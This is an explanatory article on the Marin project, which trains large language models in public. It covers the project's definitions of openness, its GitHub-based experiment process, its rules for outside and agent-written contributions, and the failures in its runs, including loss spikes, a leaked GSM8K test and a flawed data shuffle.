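# Marin: developing language models in public

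## What is Marin, and what does it mean by open development?

Marin is a project that trains large language models in public. David Hall, a research engineer, and Percy Liang, a professor of computer science, started it at Stanford University in 2024. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit. Many groups give away their finished models, but Marin is unusual in publishing its work while it is still going on. It posts the plan for a model, the code, the measurements and the arguments over what to do next before anyone knows whether the model will turn out well.

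The public could follow Marin's largest run so far as it happened. In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) pointed readers to a page on the code-hosting site GitHub with the design, the data and the predicted result, to live charts on the service Weights and Biases, and to a dashboard the team had built for the run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the finishing date and linked to a forecast of the model's score. The first stage of training in fact ended on 5 November. Four days later Larry Dial, who led the model's design, reported this in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), which plotted the whole run and marked where the team had changed the data or the settings.

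### How training works, and where Marin records it

A language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, software feeds it a very large amount of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more likely, and repeats. The 535B run processed 46.1 million tokens at each such step and 18 trillion in total, or about 390,000 steps.

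Engineers track a model's progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, and a model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would have a loss of about 11.8. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) gave the team's forecast for a run that spring as 2.252. A model would have that loss if it gave every correct token a probability of about 10.5 percent.

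Losses in the charts are not comparable if they were measured on different texts. Dial notes that one Marin model has a lower training loss than another partly because it was trained on more computer code, which is easier to predict. A low loss also does not make a model a useful assistant. A freshly pretrained model, or base model, mostly continues whatever text a user gives it. A later stage, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions or work through a task.

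Marin keeps its records with existing programming tools. On GitHub, an issue is a numbered discussion page, which software projects mostly use to report faults. Marin uses issues for its experiments, and says that every experiment has one. The issue states what the experimenter will change, at what scale, what they will measure and what result they expect. The results go on the same page later. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other people can review line by line and object to before a maintainer accepts it. Weights and Biases records a run's measurements and displays them during training. Marin makes these pages public, though companies commonly keep them private.

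### Three levels of openness

A model has *open weights* when anyone can download its trained parameters, even if its training data and code stay private. In Marin's usage, a model is *open source* when the weights, training code and training data are all public, without restrictive licenses. *Open development* also makes the research process public, so anyone can follow the work as it happens and contribute to it.

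Suppose a laboratory makes a model called Heron that does remarkably well on a school mathematics test. If the laboratory releases only the weights, users can download Heron, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own texts, but they cannot find out whether the training data included the test questions. If it did, the score would mean very little. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses the term "open distribution" for this situation, in which users can run a model but cannot see what its makers trained it on or why it behaves as it does.

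If Heron is open source, the reader can search the training data for the test questions. With enough computing power, they could also remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and see how far the score drops. But they still see only the laboratory's final recipe. Its engineers may have tried six data mixtures and dropped five, or restarted the run twice after the loss shot up, and an open-source release need not mention any of this.

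Under open development, the reader could have found the plan for Heron months earlier, along with the score its makers expected, and could have checked afterwards that nobody had changed that target. The five abandoned mixtures would be on record too. More importantly, the reader could have posted a warning about the mathematics data during the run, which might have changed the model. Marin itself had to repeat the last phase of one run after finding contamination from a mathematics dataset, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

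"Open-weight" and "open-source" have roughly the same meanings outside the project as inside it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses much the same definitions in a Harvard guest lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). He classes Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight, and Marin as open-source, along with EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. He also calls openness a spectrum. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere in the middle because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

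The line between the second and third levels is less settled. Stanford HAI would accept a thorough, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself, which is looser than Marin's rule. But HAI's standard for open source also includes a real way for outsiders to contribute, which Marin counts under open development. HAI is connected to Marin through Hall, who was a research engineering lead at HAI in 2025. EleutherAI and the BigScience workshop had built models with open communities of contributors before Marin did.

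### From one engineer to ten

Hall and Liang, working within Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, first aimed to build a fully open-source model that matched Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They got their computing power from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). They initially received 512 TPU cores, a large increase for the project at the time.

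Marin launched publicly in May 2025 with the release of Marin 8B. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the model beat Llama on 14 of 19 benchmarks. Hall says 16 of 19, but he counts benchmarks on which Marin "matched or exceeded" Llama. Both counts come from the project's side, as does most of what is known about its early history. The two Google articles on Marin are also partly advertisements for Google's chips and software.

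Marin 32B, a model four times as large, followed immediately. By June 2025, graduations, internships and holidays had left the project with one full-time research engineer and a few doctoral students who offered advice. Much of the hardware was preemptible, so Google could take it back in the middle of a job. The engineer kept Marin 32B going through the summer while mostly working on other things. Hall later concluded that Marin had "more or less exhausted" what one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure and spare computing power.

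Around this time Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, offered to take in the project. Hammerbacher had founded the nonprofit in 2024 with David Siegel, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks to bring frontier AI capabilities to academic researchers. Marin joined in the summer of 2025 and grew over the following year from one full-time worker to ten, all employed by Open Athena. The new staff wrote a scheduler that spreads jobs over computers around the world and a system for selecting and mixing training data. Hall says that with the larger staff, the project hardly slowed down in the weeks before the 535B launch, when Hall was first on a family vacation and then ill with chikungunya. A year earlier, when Marin had one full-time worker, Hall could not take a proper holiday.

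The hardware for that launch came from a second donor, the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, whose co-founder Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia. The team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on 15 July 2026 and aimed to produce the best model it could by December. Dial describes a schedule of about 25 days to get everything working, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. During the setup period, the engineers had to move all their software from the Google chips Marin had been borrowing to Nvidia's.

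The later models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A name like "535B-A23B" means that the model has 535 billion parameters in total, with 23 billion active for each token. Delphi is a separate family of models in a range of sizes, which the team uses to work out how performance improves with more computing power.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Training tokens |
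|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Marin 8B | 8 billion | more than 12 trillion |
| October 2025 | Marin 32B | 32 billion | about 6.4 trillion |
| May 2026 | Delphi suite | up to 25 billion | about 600 billion (largest model) |
| May 2026 | 129B-A16B | 129 billion, 16 billion active | 1 trillion |
| October 2026 | Snowball 67B-A2B | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion |
| November 2026 | 535B-A23B | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion |

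The dates are release or announcement dates, except those for 129B-A16B and 535B-A23B, which are when pretraining ended. The day for Marin 32B, 25 October, comes from LLM Reference's directory entry *Marin 32B Base*. The Delphi figures come from *About Delphi*, a copy of the team's own description on the site of a vendor, FriendliAI.

The team does not appear to have released the finished 535B model by early December 2026. A gap of some weeks would be normal, because the team also wants to use the model for post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) counts more than 100 post-trained variants of Snowball, the smaller model before it. Of these, 14 make up the direct lineage of the version that the team released on 29 October.

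### The case for working in public

Hall and Liang take the idea of open development from open-source software. Large projects such as Linux publish the source code of each new version, but their developers also work in a shared repository where anyone can read bug reports, proposed changes and design debates, and submit fixes. By this analogy, an open-weight model is like a program distributed only in compiled form, which outsiders can run but can't inspect to see how it was made. An open-source model is like a program released with its source code. Marin's founders want the equivalent of the shared repository as well, and the project is open to anyone who wants to try a new architecture, training algorithm, dataset or evaluation.

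Hall made the argument at more length with Srikanth Kilaru, a product manager at Google. In *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Kilaru and Hall (2025) propose widening the word "open" to cover the whole scientific process behind a model, from the methods for preparing data to the training logs. They expect this to build trust, because other researchers can check and reproduce the work. They also think the untidy parts of training are worth showing to people who want to learn how such models really get built. While training Marin 8B, the team switched hardware partway through, brought in better data as it became available, and adjusted the learning rate and other settings. A conventional write-up would gloss over most of these changes.

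Open Athena bases its case for openness more on how science works than on how software is developed. It holds that science, including AI research, advances when people can observe, propose explanations and dispute them. The nonprofit compares AI to the microscope and genome sequencing, discoveries that became instruments for making further discoveries. It warns that public research will fall behind private research if nobody outside the companies can inspect the instrument or experiment on it. In Stanford HAI's article, which does not discuss Marin, Landay notes that the transformer (the design underlying today's language models) and mixture-of-experts routing both came out of published work that other groups could analyze and build on.

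The analogy with open-source software is limited by the computing power that large models require. A volunteer can rebuild Linux on a laptop, but repeating the 535B run would take hundreds of specialized processors and nearly three months. Open Athena accepts that most academic groups, and even most commercial ones, can't compute on this scale, but holds that scientists can fully understand the technology only by building and studying models near the frontier. The project therefore relies on donors. According to the Google Open Source Blog, Marin also tests a more practical hypothesis, that a small team using open software and data can train serious models if it has good tools, a stable platform and a transparent process.

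Dial argues that Marin's models can be useful without matching the best available. A model that falls short of the current best is worth little to a laboratory that wants to be users' first choice, but a somewhat weaker model loses only some of its value for a laboratory that wants to approach the frontier. Dial puts Marin in the second group and concludes that, for a first attempt at this scale, a design that was likely to finish on time was worth more than a riskier one that might have scored higher.

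## How does an experiment go from proposal to result, and how can outsiders take part?

Before Marin commits months of computing power to a large model, it uses small models to settle narrower questions, such as which optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) to use, how to split text into tokens, and whether a new dataset helps. Marin's written guidelines set out the steps each of these experiments should follow.

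An experiment begins as a GitHub issue, with one person responsible for it. In Marin's example, the plan is to compare three optimizers on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 28 billion tokens. The issue should also name the metrics for judging the outcome and link to the Weights and Biases charts. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis in advance, such as that optimizer A will be faster, which Marin counts as preregistration.

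The contributor next submits the code in a pull request. They run a tiny version of the experiment on a local graphics processor (GPU) to check that it works. They also turn on Marin's dry-run setting, which is off by default according to Marin's *Executor API*, so that reviewers can look over the full experiment and its estimated cost before it runs. The full experiment goes ahead only if the reviewers approve the code and the output of the small check. Afterwards the experimenter posts the results and an analysis on the original issue. If the results raise a new question, Marin prefers a new issue that links back to the first, so that no experiment stays open for long.

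This is looser than preregistration in medicine, where researchers must name the outcome they will measure and usually cannot change it quietly. Marin accepts "a hypothesis or goal", so an experimenter can state an aim without predicting anything. It also tells people to update the issue's description as they work. GitHub stores the earlier versions, though, so a reader can usually check whether a hypothesis changed after the results came in.

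### Tracing a result back to its code

In Marin's software, an experiment is a set of steps, some of which need the output of others. Marin's introductory example has two steps. The first converts TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, into tokens. The second trains a tiny model on those tokens for 100 training steps, so it cannot start until the first has finished. A serious experiment may have many more steps for downloading, filtering, mixing, training and testing, linked in the same way. Programmers call this arrangement a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow runs from each step to the steps that depend on it and no path of arrows leads back to where it started.

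The steps pass data to one another through ordinary files. Marin's *Executor framework* gives two reasons for this. Each step can handle very large datasets in whatever way suits it, and people can inspect the intermediate results, even while a step is still writing them. Someone who suspects that a filter is discarding good documents can therefore check its output.

The issue number links an experiment's code to its discussion. For example, the first phase of Marin 32B has issue 1295 and an experiment file called exp1295_32b, according to Marin's retrospective on that model. Running the file launches all the jobs in the experiment and produces a record of its steps. Marin's *Experiments* explains that readers can view this record in the data browser, a web tool for looking through Marin's data and experiments. They can follow links from it to the Weights and Biases charts and to the dashboard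 of Iris, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines.

A reader also needs to know which version of a dataset or model a run used. Marin changed its method for tracking this around the middle of 2026. Marin's tutorial *Executor 101* illustrates the old method with two steps. The first writes out the numbers from 0 to 99, and the second calculates their sum, minimum and maximum. The outputs go into folders called data-d50b06 and stats-b5daf3. The endings are hashes, short codes that the software computes from a step's settings and from everything the step depends on. If someone runs the same experiment again, the software finds both folders and skips the work. If they change a setting in the first step that counts toward the hash, both folders get new names, because the second step depends on the first.

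That made it hard to confuse old results with new ones, but the names meant nothing to people, and one small change could give every later output a new address. Marin's *Lazy artifacts* describes the current system, in which each output has a readable name and a date, such as version 2026.06.28 of a particular checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). The software still computes a code, which Marin calls a fingerprint, from the settings, but uses it only to warn people.

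If the tutorial's author lengthens the list to 200 numbers but forgets to change the version, the new software will log a warning and return the stored answer, 4,950, instead of the correct sum, 19,900. The old software would have recalculated the sum, provided the author had marked the list's length as a setting that triggers recalculation when changed. Marin wants authors to decide deliberately when to create a new version, and reviewers can insist that they do so. This makes the record easier to read, but its accuracy depends more on people noticing warnings.

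### A small experiment: z-loss

In spring 2025 the team used issue 935 to decide whether future runs should include a small extra penalty called z-loss. The team had seen no serious instability while training Marin 8B, but the training loss had risen slowly, for no obvious reason, when the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) was very low.

To predict the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The probability of token *i* is exp(*x*ᵢ)/*Z*, where *x*ᵢ is its score and *Z* is the sum of exp(*x*) over the whole vocabulary. Adding 5 to every score would multiply the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities would not change. Ordinary training therefore does little to stop all the scores from drifting upward together, and very large numbers can make training unstable. Z-loss adds α(ln *Z*)² to the loss,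 which pulls ln *Z* toward zero. Marin set α to 0.0001, the value the research institute Ai2 used for OLMo 2 7B. If ln *Z* were 10, the penalty would be 0.01, which is tiny compared with a typical loss of 2 or 3.

Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* reports four runs, each of which trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Two runs lowered the learning rate along a smooth cosine curve, and the other two held it steady for most of the run before lowering it. In each pair, one run used the z-loss penalty and the other did not. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the four runs together would have used about a quarter of 1 percent of the computation that went into Marin 8B.

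Z-loss made no discernible difference to the loss or the evaluation scores in either pair, but it had a side effect the team had not expected. The weights of the model's last layer, which produces its output scores, grew considerably, although larger weights would normally mean larger scores. The weights in the normalization layer just before it shrank. The team's explanation is that z-loss in effect penalizes the two layers in combination. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters toward zero, but engineers tend to exempt normalization layers from it. Z-loss gave this layer's weights a downward push they would not otherwise have had.

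The team concluded that having z-loss on by default was "probably fine", and Marin will use it, according to its *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index of experiments with short conclusions. The decision was reasonable, but the evidence was rather thin. The team ran each setup only once, and the write-up includes a question to settle but no prediction. The runs also showed no benefit from z-loss. The better argument for it came from issue 916, a long cooldown of the 8B model in which the logits exploded and z-loss was able to control them. The 1.4B test mainly made it less likely that z-loss would do harm elsewhere.

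The index links issue 935 to its Weights and Biases report but not to the data browser, so even when an experiment is well documented, readers may have to find some of the records themselves.

Issue 524, on the choice of tokenizer, shows why a proposal should name its metric. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. This makes average loss per token useless for comparing them, since shorter tokens are easier for the model to guess. Marin instead compared bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text. The Llama 3 tokenizer did better on this measure than those of Llama 2 and GPT-NeoX, and Marin made it the standard.

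### Does the team still work this way?

For its largest models, the team now follows the procedure more closely than it once did. It opened an issue for Marin 32B in 2025, but Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the settings and started the run. The 535B model also had a public plan, and the team ran a series of smaller models to predict the result before starting the full run.

In *Meet Our Team* (Bushwick, 2026), Gonzalo Benegas, who works on the project's DNA model, said the team had developed everything in the open from the first day. Benegas contrasted this with academic research, where peer review can delay results for a long time. Benegas and Bushwick both write or speak for Open Athena, so this is an insider account.

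GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence. The z-loss test was number 935, and by late October 2026, when Feuer wrote about the release of Snowball, the numbers had passed 10,000. Marin had added more than 9,000 issues and pull requests in about a year and a half, too many for anyone to follow by reading them in order. Feuer compares post-training to a hedge maze, and for Snowball the team drew a map that connects each post-trained variant to its data, code, experiments and design decisions. The policy for evaluating the models is also a GitHub issue.

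Some of the record is on Discord, a chat service, rather than GitHub. Feuer says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public "on GitHub and Discord". Decisions made months ago are hard to find in a chat, but Open Athena keeps a public archive of the Marin Discord, with a viewer and summaries, which should help.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence, now do part of the research, and Marin has adapted its procedure for them. An early version of the instructions, *agent-research*, was in circulation by March 2026. A fuller version from June, *run-research*, covers investigations that last many sessions. The agent keeps an experiment issue for the public and a more detailed logbook alongside the code. For each experiment, it records the hypothesis, the exact command, the settings, the result, its interpretation and the next step. It must update the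 issue at every significant milestone and at least every six hours, even if only to report that it is stuck.

In some ways these instructions are stricter than the guidelines for people. The agent must keep an index of negative results and say in advance what evidence would be enough to stop. It must also label each major claim "exploratory" if it rests on a single run or weak evidence, "replicated" if repeated runs agree, or "stable" if it also holds across relevant changes in model shape, random seed or hardware. The z-loss result probably falls between the first two labels, because each pair of runs happened once but the two pairs agreed.

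They are less strict about timing. The agent should open the issue early, but if it is unsure about the scope or how visible the work should be, it first asks the person it is working with. Some work could therefore begin before the public knows about it. The template also requires the agent to state only what it is trying to learn or achieve, which again allows an experiment without a prediction.

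Marin has other agent instructions for reviewing pull requests, restarting failed jobs and updating the summaries at the top of experiment issues. The guidelines open with a remark that their future reader will be an AI agent helping to enforce them.

### Ways in for outsiders

A newcomer can start with the TinyStories example, which runs on an ordinary processor, and ask questions on Discord. Marin's page on Hugging Face, the site where it posts its models, also advertises two projects for people who want to take part without joining the main effort.

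Speedrun is a competition to find the fastest way to train a model to a given quality. It was inspired by the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. The format suits outsiders because the models are small and a method's speed can be measured regardless of who proposed it. Datashop is for people who know what a model should be better at. They can upload a dataset or write a prompt for gathering suitable training text from a larger collection. Marin's introduction to its code listed both Speedrun and Datashop in December 2025, and the Hugging Face page still did in May 2026.

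Changes to Marin's shared code must follow its contribution rules. The team wants missing features and fixes for serious problems, and is unlikely to accept typo corrections, style changes or speculative reorganizations that aren't tied to an issue. Anyone unsure whether a change is wanted should open an issue or ask on Discord before writing it. New contributors must run the tests and request a review in a dedicated Discord channel, or tag a maintainer on GitHub if they can't use Discord. Their description of the change becomes part of the code's permanent history, so it should keep the evidence and caveats that a later reader would need.

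Marin's engineers use coding agents, and the project accepts outside work made with them. It refuses "drive-by" pull requests that an agent produced in one attempt. The team reasons that Marin's agents could make the same change, and that reviewing the submission would take more effort than the sender spent making it. Contributors who use agents must confirm that the change is needed and correct, and must be able to explain why it matters.

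The rule makes sense for a team of ten, but it closes off a traditional way into open-source software. Beginners have often started with small, easy fixes, which teach them how a project works and let the maintainers get to know them. Agents can now make most of these fixes in one attempt. Marin mostly needs outsiders to contribute what its own agents can't easily supply, such as new ideas or specialist knowledge, which are harder for a beginner to offer.

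Computing power is the other obstacle. The guidelines and contribution rules don't guarantee outsiders access to any, or explain how the team would choose among their requests. Contributors need a local GPU for the procedure's first small check. After that, they must either find their own machines or persuade the team to run the experiment on Marin's. Academics can apply to Google's TPU Research Cloud, as Marin's founders did.

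The full experiment runs on Marin's own machines only after a reviewer approves the pull request, so the decision formally rests with that reviewer. Staff set the priorities for the largest runs. Hall credits Larry Dial with the final specification of the 535B model, and Isaac Hodes with reducing a sprawling set of experiments to the few questions the team had to answer before launch. Outsiders could dispute those choices in public but had no vote on them.

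### Who has contributed

Marin invited everyone to join when it launched in May 2025. Seventeen months later, Feuer described Snowball as the first release with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Outsiders had taken part before that, for example by giving advice about the loss spikes in Marin 32B, but that run still depended mostly on one engineer. So for well over a year, outsiders could watch and comment, while Open Athena employees and Stanford researchers did nearly all of the substantial work.

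Feuer names several of the people who changed this. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, applied a method called Plateau Dropping to Snowball's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. This produced a better terminal agent, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany trained Snowball to correct its own mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also of Berkeley, worked on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. Lee also developed a version of Snowball that specializes in coding. Some of the outside contributors wrote about their work on their own blogs.

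All three work at well-equipped research institutions, so their example is weak evidence of how far an amateur could get. All three also worked on post-training, probably because someone who wants to improve a finished base model can download it and try an idea on a modest number of machines. Outsiders have fewer such opportunities in pretraining. They can propose a different architecture for a model of Snowball's size, but testing it at full scale would mean training on trillions of tokens, and they would almost certainly need the team to give up some of its own computing time.

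## What does the public record contain, failed runs included?

Marin's most detailed account of a run going wrong is about Marin 32B, which the team trained in 2025. The team scaled up the recipe that had worked for Marin 8B and expected to make changes along the way. It called this the Tootsie Roll process, after a candy whose makers mix a little of each day's batch into the next. The changes were larger than the team expected, and included switching to a different attention design during training and training the last phase twice.

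### The loss spikes in Marin 32B

A loss spike is a sudden rise in loss during training. Marin 32B had many more spikes than Marin 8B or a trial run with 70 billion parameters, but for about 70,000 steps the loss soon came back down each time. Liang posted a chart. According to a June 2025 report from Marin, some people said the run was doomed and others hedged, while a few people the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine. The model was also performing much better than Marin's earlier ones for the computing power it had used, so the team continued the run.

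Meanwhile the engineers tried to reduce the spikes. At each step, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. Spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients. Gradients normally had an overall size of about 0.2, so around step 56,400 the engineers lowered the maximum from 1.0 to 0.2. When that didn't work, they limited the parameter updates, shrinking any that were more than two standard deviations above the recent average. They also borrowed a rule from Ai2's OLMo for skipping such updates. In its retrospective on the run, Marin says these measures softened the spikes but never removed them. The engineers also accidentally trained without the limit on updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made things worse.

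Then the loss spiked. The rise was small, but the loss settled at a higher level than before. The team returned to its checkpoint from step 80,000 and first tried a restart it called "necromancy", in which it rebuilt the optimizer's record of recent updates. This calmed the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Next, the team replaced the optimizer, AdamW, with a newer one called Muon. The loss looked good at first but then kept climbing. The team had not had time to tune Muon for this model, so the failure is weak evidence against Muon. Marin later used a variant of it to train most of the parameters in the 535B model.

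The repair that worked was QK-Norm, a change to the model's attention layers, which let each token use information from earlier ones. An attention layer computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *k* for each token it might draw on. It scores each match as *q*·*k*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector (128 in Marin 32B), and converts the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73 and 27 percent. But if the queries and keys all grow four times as long, the scores become 32 and 16, and the first token gets practically all the weight. A small change in the parameters can then abruptly shift the model's attention from one token to another.

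QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard length before the layer compares them. With *d* at 128, no score can then exceed √128, or about 11.3, unless the model learns an extra multiplier that lengthens the vectors again. The team switched to the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, which includes QK-Norm, but kept the parameters from step 80,000 and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps) and settled slightly below its old level, and the spikes stopped.

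This is fairly strong evidence for QK-Norm, because the failed repairs had started from the same checkpoint. The team knew that other laboratories recommended it but left it out because the 8B model and the 70B trial were stable without it. In Marin's retrospective, the team attributes this decision to hubris and says it should have tested QK-Norm earlier. The spikes mattered, as the pessimists had thought, but the run was recoverable.

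### A leaked test and a poor shuffle

At step 160,000 the team began a cooldown, a late phase of training in which developers lower the learning rate and add better data. The first attempt, called Bison, lasted 32,000 steps and used 1.074 trillion tokens. The resulting model did well on most benchmarks, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

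The cause turned out to be leaked GSM8K test questions in a bundle of math data. The team had already changed its code to leave that file out, but the run used an older copy still stored on the cluster. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these seem to have lowered it because of how they were formatted. The leaked solutions were in plain text, while the standard version of the test used examples with small calculations marked off in double angle brackets. Having been trained on the same problems without these marks, the model assigned the marks very low probability. It did much better when the team removed them. The leak may not explain everything, because the model also did poorly on MATH, a harder test that the team had no reason to think had leaked.

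The second fault appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there. The loss on separate validation texts did not change, so the model was probably fine and the training data had changed. The team had not changed the data mixture, so it suspected the shuffle, which used the formula *p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N* to choose the document for position *x* in a dataset of *N* documents, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*.

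Suppose a dataset has ten documents, numbered 0 to 9, of which the first five are about chemistry and the rest about law. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the model reads them in the order 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, which mixes the subjects reasonably well. Every document appears exactly once as long as *a* and *N* have no common factor. But *a* = 1 also meets that condition, and the order is then 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, so the model reads all the law documents in a row. In a dataset of billions of documents, such a stretch could last for thousands of steps. Marin used the formula because the software could calculate any document's place when needed, without storing the whole order.

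For the second attempt, Mantis, the team went back to step 160,000 and adopted a Feistel shuffle, a method also used in cryptography. It splits the binary digits of a document's number into two halves and uses each half in turn to scramble the other. Each round is reversible, so every document still appears exactly once, and the software needs no stored list. The team also replaced the contaminated math bundle with other math data and added educational Python code partway through the run.

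The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, MATH from 10.4 to 15.3, the programming test HumanEval from 29.3 to 42.7, and the average over 19 benchmarks from 63.0 to 65.2. The team calls Mantis better in almost every respect and mentions slight declines on three benchmarks, but its table shows six, most of them tiny. More importantly, the shuffle, the math data and the code data all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. To separate their effects, the team would have had to repeat the cooldown several times, and Bison alone had used a sixth as many tokens as the finished model.

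Marin has since made its checks for leaked tests more systematic. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the system that prepared the data for Marin's latest large run. The system removes any document flagged for sharing 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which took out 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the starting collection. This should catch a file like the one in Bison, because the questions were worded the same way, but it will miss paraphrased questions.

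### Smaller failures

Many of Marin's experiments found no benefit. In issues 845 to 847, the team converted text from Wikipedia, arXiv (a repository of scientific papers) and StackExchange (a group of question-and-answer sites) to a simple format called Markdown, and tried each set in a short cooldown. According to Marin's index of experiments, none of the three produced a major improvement over the control. These results gave no strong reason to include or exclude the data, and Marin 32B's cooldown included Markdown versions of Wikipedia and arXiv, along with Marin's own version of StackExchange.

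Related tests for Marin 8B help explain such results. Adding more text from respected sources such as Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but did not improve scores on question-answering tasks. Marin suggests in its retrospective that this is because these sources contain fewer multiple-choice questions and other task-like passages than the wider web. Adding FLAN, a collection of worked tasks, made up for this. The best mixture was 70 percent ordinary training data, 15 percent FLAN and 15 percent high-quality text. A mixture with 30 percent FLAN and no high-quality text did worse than ordinary data alone.

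The retrospective also includes some plain mistakes. Hall meant to evaluate a slowly changing average of the model's parameters but got the direction of the averaging wrong, so the early scores were close to those of the unaveraged model. The team discovered partway through that it had been using Llama 2's method of encoding token positions in a model based on Llama 3.

Before the 535B launch, the team looked for faults of this kind. Dial spent the preceding month running the hardware as much as possible and checking charts by eye for anything unexpected. In one bug, an error in a calculation split across processors made the measured size of the model's output layer collapse (issue 8073). It affected about one run in ten, and only about one step in 10,000 within those runs. A short test could easily have missed it, but at that rate the full run of about 390,000 steps could have hit it dozens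 of times.

Another fault involved Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of a set of parameters fixed during training. The team applied it to the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. This looked safe at the normal learning rate, where the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. The largest spike was about 60 times the median at 1.2 times the normal rate, and about 700 times the median at 1.4 times the normal rate. The team stopped applying Hyperball to the embedding (issue 5773).

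The team also found that without z-loss, the loss could grow out of control when a model trained on far more text than is usual for its size (issue 8227). *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that gradients in the small trial runs had grown to more than 20 times as large as was normal in Marin 32B, and that follow-up tests showed training could fail completely. The team kept z-loss in the recipe.

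### Forecasts made before training

The public record also includes forecasts of the loss, which the team publishes before Marin's large runs start. These forecasts rely on scaling laws. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the loss falls predictably, following a power law, as the model, the data and the computing power grow. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so a team can train several small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to a model too expensive to try out.

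Suppose a small run has a loss of 3.00 and one with ten times the computing power has a loss of 2.85, which is 5 percent lower. If the pattern holds, two more tenfold increases would bring the loss to about 2.71 and then 2.57. Real fits are more complicated, partly because no model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has to level off somewhere. Errors in these forecasts look smaller than they are, because a small change in loss corresponds to a much larger change in computing power. In this example, lowering the loss by 1 percent would take about 1.6 times as much computing power, and lowering it by 0.2 percent would take about a tenth more.

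The forecast for the largest Delphi model was within 0.2 percent of the final loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the same family. The forecast used 300 times less computing power than the run. The 0.2 percent figure doesn't apply to Marin's forecasts of benchmark scores, which are harder to make because a small model may score no better than chance even while it is improving. The team first predicts the probability a model will give to correct answers, which changes smoothly, and then uses results from other models to convert that probability into a score.

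The next forecast, in spring 2026, was a loss of 2.252 for the 129B model. Liang reported that the run beat the forecast, and Hall put the result within 1 percent of it, so the final loss must have been between about 2.229 and 2.252. Dial says Snowball also landed within 1 percent of its target and neither run had a loss spike. These forecasts were good, but somewhat less precise than Delphi's.

In a comment on issue 8435, the team predicted the 535B model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Before that, the team trained four models, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, with about 1 percent of the computing power planned for the main run. According to 虎嗅网, these small runs served to detect faults as well as to make the forecast. In some of them, the gradients grew for the first 40 percent of training and then shrank, so the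 engineers would know not to panic if the same happened in the large model.

Hall wrote in early September, when the run was only a few weeks old, that it was in line with the predictions. This was an interim result, because the forecast is tested against the Paloma score at the end of pretraining.

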